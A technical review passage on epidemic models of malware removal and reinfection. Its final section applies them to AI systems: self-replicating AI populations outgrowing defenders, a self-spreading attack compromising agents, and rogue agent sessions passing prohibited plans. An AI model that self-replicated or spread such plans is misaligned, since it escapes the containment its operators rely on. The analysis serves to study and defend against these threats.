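Real hosts rarely fall into two neat groups. Suppose instead that each host has its own constant removal rate and that these rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with shape α and mean α/b. Averaging the hosts' exponential survival curves gives

S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−α)

The hazard at age t is α/(b + t), which falls towards zero as t grows. At high ages, the share of infections that survive follows a power law, falling in proportion to t^(−α). With α = 1, for example, each doubling of age only halves the number of survivors.

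The mean lifetime is b/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, so many hosts have rates close to zero that the mean is infinite, and so is R for any positive β. No real host lasts forever, so in practice the average depends on where the tail is cut off, and if the true cut-off is unknown, it is set by the length of the study.

The median phishing site lifetime was 5.46 hours, and 12% of sites lasted beyond 4.5 days. A power-law curve through these two published figures has α = 0.53, so its mean is infinite. The mean lifetime measured under this curve would grow with the length of the study, from 64 hours over 30 days to 90 hours over 60 days and 215 hours over a year.

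Lee and colleagues may well have had such a limit. For seven of the ten most imitated brands, the longest-lived site lasted between 30 and 31.4 days. Natural lifetimes are unlikely to cluster so closely, so the crawler may have stopped following many sites after about a month. In that case, the published mean is too low.

Other standard curves, such as the Weibull and the lognormal, pass through the same two points. The Weibull's hazard can rise or fall steadily with age, and the logarithm of a lognormal lifetime follows a normal distribution.

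| Curve | Still online after 30 days | Mean within 30 days | Full mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 1.3% | 50 hours | 58 hours |
| Lognormal | 2.7% | 57 hours | about 140 hours |
| Power law | 4.4% | 64 hours | infinite |

The three distributions are hard to tell apart within the first month, especially since the measured mean is uncertain. Yet for the same β, the lognormal gives an R more than twice as high as the Weibull. Choosing between them because one fits slightly better means guessing what happened after the study ended.

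### Hosts with a limited number of targets

A worm that scans the whole internet has effectively unlimited targets at first. Malware that spreads through shared folders or an office network soon runs out of neighbours to infect, so surviving longer adds fewer new infections than it would for the worm.

If removed hosts become immune, each link between two hosts can pass on the infection at most once. What matters is then the transmissibility, T, the chance that an infected host infects a given neighbour before its own removal. Taitelbaum and Assaf (2026), in *Extreme outbreaks in non-Markovian epidemics on complex networks*, give a formula for any distribution of infection and removal times. With n neighbours per host, a steady rate of β/n along each link and a lifetime L, it becomes

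T = 1 − average of e^(−βL/n)

Each new host caught the infection from one neighbour and can pass it to the other n − 1, so R = (n − 1)T. With ten neighbours and β = 0.2, a constant removal rate with a mean removal time of 10.9 days gives R = 1.6, but the mixture gives only 0.76. A slow host would infect 20 others if targets were unlimited, but here it infects six of its nine remaining neighbours. With 100 neighbours, the constant rate gives 2.1 and the mixture gives 1.8. Variation in removal times can therefore stop a worm that spreads only locally, even though it leaves R unchanged for an internet-wide worm.

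In *Impact of non-Markovian recovery on network epidemics*, Röst, Vizi and Kiss (2016) proved that for gamma and uniform removal times with a fixed mean, more variance lowers R. They found the same numerically for the lognormal. In their gamma example with 15 neighbours, R falls from 3.4 to 2.9 as the variance quadruples. Taitelbaum and Assaf found that the width of the removal-time distribution has a sizeable effect only when the distribution is much wider than an exponential. An exponential's standard deviation equals its mean, while the standard deviation of the phishing lifetimes is about twice their mean, so malware removal times may often vary enough for the effect to be sizeable.

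Models with reinfection give a different answer, at least approximately. *Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with general infection and cure times* (Cator, van de Bovenkamp and Van Mieghem, 2013) derives the threshold for an SIS model on any network, using a mean-field approximation that ignores how neighbours influence each other's state. Under this approximation, spread can persist if the average number of infection attempts along a link during one infection exceeds the reciprocal of the network's spectral radius. For a constant infection rate, that average is the rate multiplied by the mean lifetime of an infection, whatever the shape of the lifetime distribution.

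The approximation needs a finite mean lifetime. It was less accurate on a grid, where each host has only a few neighbours. Most of the simulations varied the infection times and kept removal times exponentially distributed, so they are a weaker test of the claim about removal times.

Starnini, Gleeson and Boguñá, in *Equivalence between non-Markovian and Markovian dynamics in epidemic spreading processes*, explain why the result for removal can't be exact. Suppose an infected host has an infected neighbour with no other links. The neighbour must have caught the infection from that host, so the host has usually been infected for longer. If the removal hazard changes with the age of the infection, the host's removal rate then depends on the state of its neighbours. Starnini and colleagues conclude that no single effective removal rate exists in this case, and show that a constant-rate model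 can reproduce the steady state only when removal times are exponentially distributed.

Newer simulations suggest that the shape of the removal-time distribution matters somewhat even when hosts can be reinfected. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Consequences of non-Markovian healing processes on epidemic models with recurrent infections*, simulated hosts that become susceptible again after a period of immunity. Removal times narrower than an exponential lowered the threshold, making spread easier, on random networks with six neighbours per host, but made no significant difference on networks where a few hosts have a very large share of the links. The study did not test distributions wider than an exponential, which are the kind needed for malware data.

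*Large deviations in non-Markovian stochastic epidemics* (Shmunik and Assaf, 2025) reports that a wider or narrower spread of waiting times can greatly change the size of an outbreak or how long an infection persists. But its waiting time for removal is the gap until the next removal anywhere in the population, not the lifetime of one infection, so a modeller can't simply insert host lifetimes into this model.

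### Removal that follows the host's own schedule

Owners reboot a camera whether or not it has Mirai. An infection that arrives at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap between reboots than a short one. If nine gaps in ten last one day and the tenth lasts 100 days, the mean gap is 10.9 days, but the mean wait from infection to reboot is 46 days. An analyst who used the average number of reboots per day as γ would overestimate it by a factor of four.

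Mathematicians have studied this arrangement as the renewal contact process, in which each host sits on a grid and can infect its neighbours. *Contact process under renewals I* (2018) proved that if the gaps between cures have a heavy enough tail, the critical infection rate is zero, meaning the infection has a chance of surviving forever however slowly it spreads. In *Renewal Contact Processes* (2021), Fontes, Mountford and colleagues showed that the critical rate is above zero if the gaps meet a condition slightly stronger than having a finite mean. They left open whether a finite mean is enough by itself.

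An infection can survive in this way with only a few hosts. Fontes, Gomes and Sanchis (2019), in *Contact Process under heavy-tailed renewals on finite graphs*, considered small connected networks in which the gaps have a power-law tail with an exponent α between 0.5 and 1. By their formulas, when α = 0.75, an infection can survive indefinitely on five hosts at any infection rate, but always dies out on three or fewer. Real devices are eventually retired, so no infection would last forever, but the result shows that a handful of rarely rebooted devices could keep reinfecting each other for as long as they remain in service.

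At the opposite extreme, removing malware from every host at the same fixed interval ends all infections at the same time. de Carvalho and de Lima (2026) note in *Improved Survival Results for the One-Dimensional Renewal Contact Process* that no infection can then survive, however fast it spreads. They proved that if the gaps between removals vary continuously, however narrowly, a fast enough infection can survive even on a simple line of hosts. Rebooting an entire network at once can therefore eliminate an infection that could survive if each device were rebooted equally often but at different times.

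### Choosing a distribution and reporting its tail

Modellers should examine the observed survival curve before choosing a formula. If the curve shows a steady hazard, a single constant rate is adequate. If the hazard falls over time, two or three groups with different constant rates are often the simplest choice, because each group fits into the standard equations. It is best to define the groups by something observable, such as device type or provider, so that modellers can check the group sizes and update them when the malware moves to other hosts.

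Smooth curves such as the lognormal need fewer assumptions about groups but are harder to put into equations. Simulation avoids that difficulty. *Fast and exact simulations of stochastic epidemics on static and temporal networks* (2024) describes simulations in which the removal rate can depend on the time since infection, including an example with lognormal removal times on networks of 100,000 nodes.

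The mean and standard deviation of removal times are not enough to choose a distribution. Röst and colleagues compared gamma, lognormal and Weibull removal times with the same mean and variance, and the resulting epidemics differed widely. The modeller should therefore run the model with at least two distributions that fit the data about equally well but have different tails.

Estimates of R are also imprecise when the sample contains few long-lived hosts. If a study finds ten long-lived hosts among 100, their true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. In the worked mixture, that range puts R between 1.2 and 3.8, while the median stays between 0.7 and 1 day. R can therefore be uncertain even when the median has a narrow margin of error.

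The part of the mean that lies beyond the end of the data needs a separate estimate. If a study lasts T days, then:

mean lifetime = area under S(t) up to T + S(T) × mean remaining life after T

The first term and S(T) come from the data, but the mean remaining life is an assumption. A modeller should say so and give a low and a high value, with a reason for each. The modeller should also publish T and the number of hosts still infected at T with the estimate.

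About 30% of QSnatch infections of storage devices were still present after 180 days. The published points on the survival curve imply that infections lasted an average of roughly 90 days within that period. If the remaining infections end at the overall measured rate of 0.0084 per day, they last another 119 days on average, and the mean lifetime of all infections is about 126 days. If they end only when owners retire the devices, after another seven years on average, the mean is about 860 days. With a β of 0.005 per day, R would be 0.6 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, so we could not tell from these data alone whether such malware would keep spreading.

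## Choosing between models with and without reinfection

A survival curve shows how long infections last, but not what happens to the machines afterwards. SIR models assume that the machines become immune, and SIS models assume that they become susceptible again. This is the only difference between the two in the tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014). To choose between them, a modeller has to know whether the malware can infect the same machine again by the same route, and how soon.

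For Code Red, the choice of model depends on whether the administrator patched the server or only rebooted it. Conficker is harder to classify because it could also spread by routes that the patch did not close. A machine should count as immune only if every route the malware uses is closed. A suspended hosting account fits neither model because it leaves the population, and any replacement needs a separate term.

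The time to reinfection matters because the model covers a limited period. If reinfection usually takes years and the forecast covers three months, SIR is adequate. If reinfection takes minutes, the modeller can treat a series of short infections as one long infection, because the two are almost the same.

### A model that covers both cases

Let p be the share of removals that also make the machine immune, which for simplicity we can call patching. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes back to the susceptible pool. With P for the number of patched machines:

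dS/dt = −βI(S/N) + (1 − p)γI

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − γI

dP/dt = pγI

Setting p = 1 gives SIR and p = 0 gives SIS. The equation for I doesn't contain p, so the threshold and early growth are the same for every value of p. Infection counts from the first weeks of an outbreak therefore can't show which model is right.

*On the critical behavior of the Susceptible-Infected-Recovered (SIR) model* (2010) connects the two models differently, through temporary immunity. The model becomes SIR if immunity is permanent and SIS if there is none. A model with temporary immunity suits protection that can lapse, as when an owner resets a router and restores its factory password.

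With p = 0 and R above 1, the infection never ends. New infections balance removals when the infected share of machines reaches 1 − γ/β. *Immunization of complex networks* notes that researchers generally use SIS for infections that settle at a steady level like this.

With any p above 0, the infection must die out if the population is closed, meaning that no new vulnerable machines join it. Every removal patches p machines on average and there are only N machines to patch, so there can be at most about N/p infections. If p is small, that is still a very large number, and the infection can persist for years. During the long decline, the susceptible share settles near (1 − p)γ/β and the current reproduction number near 1 − p. The infected total then falls at a rate of about

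pγ

For example, suppose 100 of 100,000 vulnerable machines are infected at the start, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day. R is then 3, and the average infection lasts ten days.

| | p = 0 (SIS) | p = 0.1 | p = 1 (SIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest infected share | 67% | 57%, on day 49 | 30%, on day 38 |
| Infected after 100 days | 67% | 36% | 0.4% |
| Infected after one year | 67% | 2.5% | none |
| Fewer than one machine infected | never | after about 3 years | after about 6 months |
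| Patched in the end | none | 70% | 94% |
| Infections per machine | 24 a year, without end | 7 in all | 0.94 in all |

At p = 0.1, the total falls by only 1% a day, although each infection is as short as in the SIR case.

Starting from the middle column, doubling either the cleanup parameter γ or the patching parameter p makes the late decline twice as fast. But doubling γ lowers the peak from 57% to 21%, while doubling p lowers it only to 51%, because patching takes time to shrink the susceptible pool.

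New vulnerable machines can keep an infection going even if owners patch every machine they clean. If machines retire at a rate δ and an equal number of new vulnerable ones replace them, the infected share in the long run is

δ(1 − (γ + δ)/β) / (δ + pγ)

With a seven-year average life, this is 67% for p = 0, 2.5% for p = 0.1 and 0.26% for p = 1. The 0.26% level may never be reached, because after the first wave the susceptible pool needs more than two years to refill enough for infections to grow again. By then the malware will probably have died out unless it arrives again from outside.

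### Reinfection also lowers the threshold on sparse networks

The threshold is the same for every p only if any machine can reach any other. On a network with few links, an infected host in the SIR model soon has only immune or infected neighbours, but in the SIS model its neighbours can be infected again after they recover. *On the critical behavior of the Susceptible-Infected-Recovered (SIR) model* compares the two models on a square grid, where each host has four neighbours. Every event in the simulation is either an infection attempt or a removal. For the infection to spread, attempts must make up at least 62% of events under SIS and 82% under SIR, which correspond to β/γ thresholds of about 1.6 and 4.7.

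The effect has the same direction on networks where a few hosts have a very large share of the links, according to *Spreading processes in "post-epidemic" environments. II. Safety patterns on scale-free networks* (2021). If malware spreads only between neighbours and can reinfect machines, a modeller who chooses SIR could therefore wrongly predict that an outbreak will fail.

### Mirai in homes and in the laboratory

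Mirai seems an obvious case for SIS, since a reboot removes the malware but leaves the password unchanged. Çetin and colleagues tested this by reconnecting their seven rebooted devices directly to the internet, three times each. By the averages in their table, Mirai reinfected six of the seven within an hour (they report five of six in the text). The router was reinfected in under two minutes and the slowest storage unit in 47 minutes. The camera stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after each failed attempt, so Mirai's constant guessing kept it locked.

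Reinfection was rare in the field. The researchers followed the 97 customers from the first, observational phase for five months after the initial 35 days of tracking, and only five reappeared in the infection data. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%. Five in 97 over five months is a reinfection rate of about 0.00035 per day. The six laboratory devices took 21 minutes on average to be reinfected, a rate of nearly 70 per day, or about 200,000 times as high.

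Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations for the low reinfection rate:

- **Owners did more than reboot.** Many quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, and others had reset their router, which on some models closes the openings through which outsiders reach devices in the home. But most customers in the control group also stayed clean for at least 21 days, and nobody had told them about the infection.
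- **Other malware took Mirai's place.** The darknet data identified Mirai by a quirk in its scanning, so a new variant or a rival could have gone unnoticed. The researchers could not rule this out, but the original variants were still active, and none of the customers reappeared in the honeypot or Shadowserver data.
- **People use the devices only now and then.** This could explain why many infections end quickly, but not why Mirai did not return when the device came back on.
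- **The devices were unusual.** The mix of cameras, recorders, routers and storage units was similar to that in an earlier worldwide study of Mirai.

They had no good explanation for the result, though they were confident in it. The home devices may have been reachable from the internet only for a time, while the laboratory devices were always exposed, which would fit both findings. The study did not test this explanation.

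A low reinfection rate alone does not rule out SIS, because malware in that model infects each susceptible machine at a rate of βI/N, which is low when few machines are infected. A cleaned camera could therefore stay vulnerable for months before Mirai infected it again. The laboratory test makes that unlikely for a directly exposed device, so most of the cleaned devices had probably become unreachable, been secured or gone out of use. For a model of these households, a p close to 1 is the better choice, even though nobody knows why so few devices were reinfected.

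That choice is right only with a matching value of γ. The study could not distinguish a continuing infection from a reinfection within the first 35 days, so it counted both as one infection. For example, a camera might reboot every night, catch Mirai again within minutes and get a new password on the tenth day. The study would record one ten-day infection, which corresponds to γ = 0.1 and p = 1. A model that counts every reboot as a removal needs γ = 1 and p = 0.1. Both versions give the camera about ten infectious days. Combining γ = 0.1 with p = 0.1 would give about a hundred, because that combination counts the quick reinfections twice.

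The control group's removal rate of 0.10 per day already includes any quick reinfections, so it belongs in a model with p near 1. The provider's total fell by only about 0.004 per day, which would imply a p of 0.04 in a closed population. Few customers were reinfected, so newly exposed devices probably account for most of the difference.

### Cleaned websites and routers

Reinfection is more common among websites. Li and colleagues found that 22.3% of the sites flagged by Google's search team, mostly for hosting scams or manipulating search results, were hacked again within 30 days of their owners cleaning them. The share was 6.0% for sites flagged by Safe Browsing, which detects pages that attack visitors' computers. Owners who remove the visible damage often leave a backdoor, an old password or outdated software in place.

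These percentages don't directly estimate 1 − p, because a site may stay vulnerable without anyone attacking it within 30 days. The share still open to attack could be much larger. Of the repeat infections within 30 days, 85% in the search group and 77% in the Safe Browsing group came in the first 15 days. At a constant rate, half or slightly more would be expected in that period. A mixture of sites would produce this pattern if attackers quickly returned to those still open and rarely got into the others.

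The length of a site's first infection had almost no correlation with whether it was reinfected, so hasty cleanup doesn't seem to be the main cause. Of the sites with several infections, 53% took longer to clear each one, with a median increase of 9.7 days, while 36% became faster. A mixed model with a single γ can't represent this slowdown.

Moore and Clayton (2009), in *Evil Searching*, studied repeated break-ins on machines that host phishing pages. Their blog post of the same name reports that attackers broke into about 10% of these machines again within four weeks and 20% within six months. The average rate was 0.0038 per day in the first four weeks and 0.0008 over the rest of the six months, so here too the risk was highest soon after the first break-in.

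In 83% of the repeat cases, the new phishing page was in a different directory, which suggested to Moore and Clayton that a different attacker had got in by a different route. If so, fixing the first flaw would not have prevented the second break-in. Such cases belong in a model of attackers who will use any flaw, but not in a model of one particular worm.

Some cleaned machines may be at greater risk than machines that have never been infected. Moore and Clayton found that attackers used search engines to look for vulnerable software and for existing phishing pages. Where the visitor records of a site showed such searches, nearly half of the machines were compromised again within six months. These sites had left their records open to the public, so they may have been less secure to begin with.

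A recent case shows attackers returning to particular devices. BADCANDY is an implant that gives attackers control of Cisco routers and other network equipment through a flaw that Cisco has patched. A reboot removes the implant but not the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) reports that the number of infected devices in Australia fell from over 400 in late 2023 to under 200 in 2025. The number kept fluctuating, probably because attackers reinfected some devices, including ones whose owners ASD had already notified. ASD believes that the attackers can tell when the implant disappears. The mixed model assumes that a cleaned machine is no more likely to be attacked than any other vulnerable one, so it would need a separate, higher infection rate for such devices.

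### The same machines again or new ones

The number of infected machines can stay steady because of reinfection, new machines or both. Mohammed and colleagues found that infections in the Mozi botnet lasted 48.8 hours on average, with a median of 10.4 hours, yet the daily number of infected hosts stayed roughly level during ten months of measurement. An average of 48.8 hours gives a removal rate of 0.49 per day. If only 1% of removals had made the device immune, a population with no new devices would have shrunk by about three-quarters over the ten months. So either almost no device became immune, or new vulnerable devices kept arriving.

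Mohammed and colleagues could not tell reinfected devices from newly infected ones, because Mozi gives each infection a new identifier. They did find signs of new devices in Pakistan, where infections rose sharply from early September 2025. In one provider's network, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014, and most of the attacks from that network exploited a flaw in old Netgear routers. The number of identifiers per address stayed steady, so a change in addressing is an unlikely cause. They suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old devices.

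### Why a good fit does not settle the choice

Choosing whichever model better fits the infection counts can fail, as it did for Conficker. Asghari and colleagues found that an SIR model fitted their Conficker data reasonably well. SIR assumes no reinfection, but they knew that reinfection had been a major problem for some companies.

They also objected that, for some countries, different combinations of parameters fitted the SIR curve equally well. They thought this didn't matter for predicting an outbreak but ruled out comparing countries, since the comparison depends on the parameter values. More complex models would make the problem worse by adding quantities that nobody had observed. Their other objection was that epidemic models assume constant rates. That may be acceptable over the few weeks covered by studies of Code Red and Slammer, another fast worm, but it is implausible over six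 years, in which people replaced computers and changed how they used them.

The two-part curve chosen instead also fitted better in almost every country. It includes no assumption about reinfection, so its better fit is not evidence for either SIR or SIS.

The mixed model shows where the ambiguity comes from. Early growth reveals only β − γ, and the late decline reveals only the product pγ, at least when p is small. Conficker's median decline of 0.009 per week could come from any of these combinations:

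| Removal rate γ per week | Share patched at removal, p | Average infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 11 weeks |
| 0.18 | 0.05 | 5.6 weeks |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.1 weeks |

The height of the peak could help distinguish models with and without reinfection if the analyst knew how many machines were vulnerable and what share of infections the sinkhole recorded. For Conficker, neither number was known with any precision. The shape of the curve around the peak also gives some information, but changing rates can distort it as much as a different p would.

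The best advice depends on how long infections last and how many machines stay vulnerable. If the average infection lasts 11 weeks, quicker notices might shorten it considerably. But if infections last a week and 99% of the machines stay vulnerable to the worm, another notice will achieve little unless it gets the owner to close the route the worm uses to get in.

### What to measure

The most useful data are repeat infections of machines that researchers can identify, for example from customer records. The analyst should plot the share of machines not yet reinfected against time since cleanup, treating machines that leave the network as censored. If the curve drops quickly and then levels off, the size of the drop is a rough lower bound on 1 − p.

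A study must also state how long a machine has to be clean before a new sighting counts as reinfection. Li and colleagues required at least a day, Moore and Clayton required a week, and Çetin and colleagues counted no reinfections in the first 35 days. Their reinfection percentages are not comparable, so a model should pair each one with a removal rate that uses the same rule.

The second measurement is p, the share of machines on which the infection route is closed at cleanup. If a test of 100 cleaned machines finds the route closed on 30, p is about 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.21 to 0.40. The machines should be tested after a restart. Attackers who install BADCANDY typically apply a temporary patch that hides the flaw, so an infected device can look patched and become vulnerable again when its owner reboots it. If the malware has several routes, the test has to cover all of them, including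 passwords.

If neither measurement is available, the modeller should run the model with p = 0, p = 1 and at least one low value in between, such as 0.1, keeping γ and the definition of a removal the same in each run.

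## How models of AI replicators set the loss term

Several population models of AI systems appeared in 2026, and none of those described here takes its loss value from recorded removals. Some assume a number, some leave the loss as a symbol, and others fold it into a broader quantity, such as the number of successors left by an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools). Some models count AI systems that start more running copies, while others count existing agents as a harmful instruction or plan spreads from one to the next.

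### Loss and the critical population size

Crawley and Tanaka model replicators directly, counting active AI systems. A controller and its subagents count as one system, and a copy of a model's weights on a new machine counts only once it is running and can help add more systems.

During an interval of average length τ, a population of N members tries to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p and then adds κ new members for each existing one. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ of its members:

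τ dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

The population grows only if p exceeds μ/κ. If κ is 1, each success doubles the population, so a population that loses 20% of its members per interval has to succeed more than one time in five to grow.

If every agent works alone, p is the same at any population size, and so is the direction of change. If agents collaborate, p rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

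Here p_ref is the success probability at a tested population size N_ref. The collaboration gain β (not the infection rate of earlier sections) sets how quickly failures become rarer as the population grows. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

Smaller populations shrink and larger ones grow. If μ is at least as large as κ, no population can grow, because even constant success would at most offset the losses.

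In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035 and μ/κ is 0.20, which puts the threshold at about 463 agents. Doubling the population from 16 to 32 raises the success probability only from 10% to 12%, so overcoming a slightly higher loss takes a far larger population. The table shows which populations grow under the paper's main assumption about useful work (first row) and its three alternatives. The middle column gives the published values, and the other columns use the same formulas.

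| Useful work as the population grows | μ/κ = 0.10 | μ/κ = 0.20 | μ/κ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to N | above 16 | above 463 | above 21,000 |
| Rises more slowly (as N^0.72) | above 16 | above 1,714 | above 343,000 |
| Levels off (on a scale of 1,500 agents) | above 16 | above 550 | none |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | 16 to 9,600 | 761 to 2,610 | none |

In the first row, raising the loss by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.22, roughly doubles the threshold to 950 agents. If useful work levels off, no population grows once μ/κ exceeds about 0.23.

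These values are illustrative. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and ask researchers to measure how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents. The collaboration gain, β, is just as uncertain. They fitted it to published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. At μ/κ = 0.20, the threshold therefore ranges from 88 to about 1,800 agents. The benchmark also did not test whether agents can add members to a population.

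The threshold depends on κ and τ as well as the removal rate, so a measured removal rate would not be enough to determine it. With κ = 1 and the 5% daily loss used earlier, a population of 16 already grows if an attempt takes a day. If an attempt takes a week, the loss per interval, μ, is just over 0.30 and the threshold is about 22,500. Over intervals this long, the result also depends on how the daily loss is converted to a loss per interval. The equation runs in continuous time, where the matching loss is the removal rate times the interval, γτ, or 0.36, which raises the threshold to about 260,000.

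The model also assumes that an agent's risk of loss does not depend on population size. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with N, since defenders may find a larger population more easily. In their example, a 40% rise in μ/κ with each tenfold increase in population would be enough to prevent takeoff, because no population above 463 would grow.

The loss fraction could also fall as the population grows if defenders become overloaded. Suppose they can shut down at most 50 agents per interval, κ is 1, and each agent working alone succeeds 10% of the time. A population above 500 then adds more members than defenders can remove, so there is a critical population size even if the agents don't collaborate.

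### Five per cent per interaction cycle

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied compromised agents instead of new copies. They measured how often a self-spreading attack passed between agents in a laboratory, using agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, and projected the results onto a population of 40,000. They used an SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model, in which a cleaned agent can be compromised again.

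Each compromised agent contacts five others per interaction cycle. The attack's measured success rate was 40% to 84%, depending on the language model behind the agent, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new compromises per cycle. The removal rate is an assumption, with 5% of compromised agents cleared per cycle to represent occasional manual oversight. In each of 90 trials, the compromise survived five restarts, so the 5% represents only outside intervention.

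Zhang and colleagues convert per-cycle figures to continuous rates, using ln(1 + m) for infection and −ln(1 − c) for removal, where m is the number of new compromises per cycle and c is the share cleared. The compromised share of the population settles at 1 − (removal rate / infection rate). This is 95% to 97% when 5% is cleared per cycle, and still 37% to 58% when 50% is cleared.

They conclude that frequent cleanup cannot by itself prevent widespread compromise. Their formulas do give a level of cleanup that would, though it lies beyond the scenarios they ran. Growth stops when

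c = m/(1 + m)

To end the outbreak, defenders would have to clear about 81% of compromised agents per cycle at the highest spread value, 4.2, and 67% at the lowest, 2.0. If each agent contacted only one other per cycle and succeeded at the average rate of 63%, clearing 39% would be enough. This is why the 50% scenario ends the outbreak in the sparsest network.

The paper does not fix the length of a cycle in hours, and the difficulty of achieving 81% depends on that length. The average compromise has to end within 36 minutes if a cycle lasts an hour, or within a little over four days if it lasts a week. The assumed 5% likewise means a half-life of 13.5 hours with hourly cycles and about three months with weekly ones. A modeller has to choose a cycle length before inserting any measured rate, and then check that five contacts per cycle is still plausible.

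The 81% also depends on the conversion to continuous rates, which lets defenders clear some agents partway through a cycle. If defenders could clean an agent only after it had made all its contacts, each agent would compromise 4.2 others, and even clearing 100% at the end of every cycle would not stop the growth.

### Self-correction and containment in one rate

The unit is smaller still in the model by Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They count agent sessions, so one AI model can be behaving safely in one session and not in another. A session becomes "rogue" when it proposes or carries out a prohibited action, and it can pass its plan to other sessions through messages or shared files. If all sessions are alike, the reproduction number is

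R₀ = λq/γ

where λ is the rate at which a rogue session passes its plan on, q is the chance that a recipient adopts it, and γ is the rate at which rogue sessions stop being rogue.

This γ combines self-correction, in which the agent recognises that its course is unsafe and abandons it, with external containment, in which an operator quarantines or resets the session. Self-correction depends mainly on the AI model and its instructions, whereas containment depends on monitoring and on how quickly people respond, so measuring one reveals little about the other.

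The distinction between self-correction and containment matters when a modeller applies the rate to another population. Suppose sessions correct themselves at 0.5 per hour and operators contain them at 0.1 per hour, so γ is 0.6 per hour. A replicator that never abandons its own copying would be removed at only 0.1 per hour, and its reproduction number would be six times as high as the combined rate implies.

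A reset clears a session's context, after which the session can pick up a rogue plan again. A quarantined session can no longer pass on its plan but may still be following it. A session that has corrected itself still has the plan in its history, which might make a relapse more likely. The model puts all three kinds of session in one "recovered" class and does not give them permanent immunity.

Wu and colleagues give no value for the recovery rate γ and say that measuring it would require experiments on instrumented groups of agents. They did measure how often an agent carried out a prohibited action after receiving an unsafe plan already in progress. The rate was 40% to 95% across four model configurations and 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The remaining 5% to 60% includes refusals, failed attempts and timeouts, so it should not be treated as a recovery rate.

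If those shares were used as q, a rogue session would have to stop before passing its plan to an average of 2.5 others for the lowest share, or 1.05 for the highest. The true limits could be lower, because a recipient can also adopt a plan and pass it on without executing it.

Below the threshold, one rogue session leads to an outbreak of 1/(1 − R₀) sessions on average, including itself. At R₀ = 0.90 that is ten sessions. If γ were 5% lower, R₀ would be 0.947 and the average outbreak would nearly double to 19.

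### Removal inside the number of successors

Other models count how many successors each agent leaves, and that count already reflects how long the agent lasts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) divides agents into a networked class and a more isolated one. A matrix gives the number of agents of each class that one compromised agent compromises before it is removed. The matrix's spectral radius serves as R, and it is 1.092 in the baseline case and 0.381 with stronger controls. Matsuoka states that all the values behind these results are assumptions.

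The controlled case combines message isolation, quarantined imports, protected settings and faster removal, so it does not show what faster removal would achieve alone. If new compromises are proportional to the time an agent stays active, removing all compromised agents 9% faster would bring the baseline down to the threshold. If only one group were removed faster, its removal rate would have to rise by 15% for networked agents or 33% for isolated ones, a difference that a single average removal rate would not show.

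*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models agents that start other agents and has no separate loss rate. Each agent makes b attempts to start another, and the surrounding software approves each attempt with probability p. The population can escape control only if bp exceeds 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses the same kind of branching model for compromised trading agents, with k contacts in place of b attempts.

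Takashita's model could represent faster removal as a lower b, the number of attempts an agent makes over its lifetime. If an agent makes eight attempts, the approval probability p must be at most 12.5% to keep bp from exceeding 1. If defenders halve the agent's lifetime so that it makes only four attempts, the limit rises to 25%. When bp is above 1, Takashita proposes capping the total number of agents ever started. With bp = 2, a cap of 4,096 contained every simulated population, but this result was guaranteed because a population had to reach 100,000 agents to count as an escape.

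New arrivals can keep a population growing even when each member leaves fewer than one successor. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, considers an authorised population whose members sometimes produce unauthorised copies. If U is the number of unauthorised copies, b is now the average number of successors each leaves per generation, and F is the number of new arrivals, then

U(next generation) = bU + F

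If b is below 1 and F is constant, the unauthorised population settles at F/(1 − b), so halving the gap between b and 1 doubles that population. If F instead rises in proportion to an authorised population that grows by a factor a each generation, the unauthorised population eventually grows by the same factor for any b below 1.

In that case, removal affects the size of the unauthorised population, which is proportional to 1/(a − b), but not its growth rate. If the authorised population grows by 10% per generation, lowering b from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the unauthorised population to a third, but it grows back to its earlier size in about 12 generations. Removal can therefore be fast enough to stop each lineage of copies without making the total fall. The modeller also needs the number of new escapes, as with the TV boxes that arrived already infected.

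### Loss values built from data

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) presents a related model, of how AI-generated text contaminates the data used to train later AI models. It uses public figures to set a doubtful removal rate of 0.099 per month for such text, multiplying the share of AI text that detectors catch (about 85%) by the share of platforms that use them (about 12%).

That product estimates the share of all AI text that the detectors would catch, with no unit of time. Using it as a monthly rate assumes that they catch another tenth of the remaining text every month. After a year, 70% of the original text would be gone, even though the detectors run on only 12% of platforms and cannot reach text on the rest. The paper describes its calibration as illustrative and notes that nobody has quantified actual removal across platforms.

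The assumed removal rate also affects the estimate of spread. The paper calculates the infection rate by adding its loss rates to the observed growth of AI text. Without the feedback from contaminated AI models, the published values give a reproduction number of about 1.8 for the text. If the removal rate were a tenth as high, the same growth data would give 4.3.

Fitting a model to outbreak data does not necessarily produce a measured removal rate. *E-UDE* (2026), a model of ordinary malware, reports γ = 0.98 per day after training on data from the Witty worm. But γ started at 0.95, and all four reported parameters ended about 3% from their starting values, so the fitted rate may largely reflect the initial guess.

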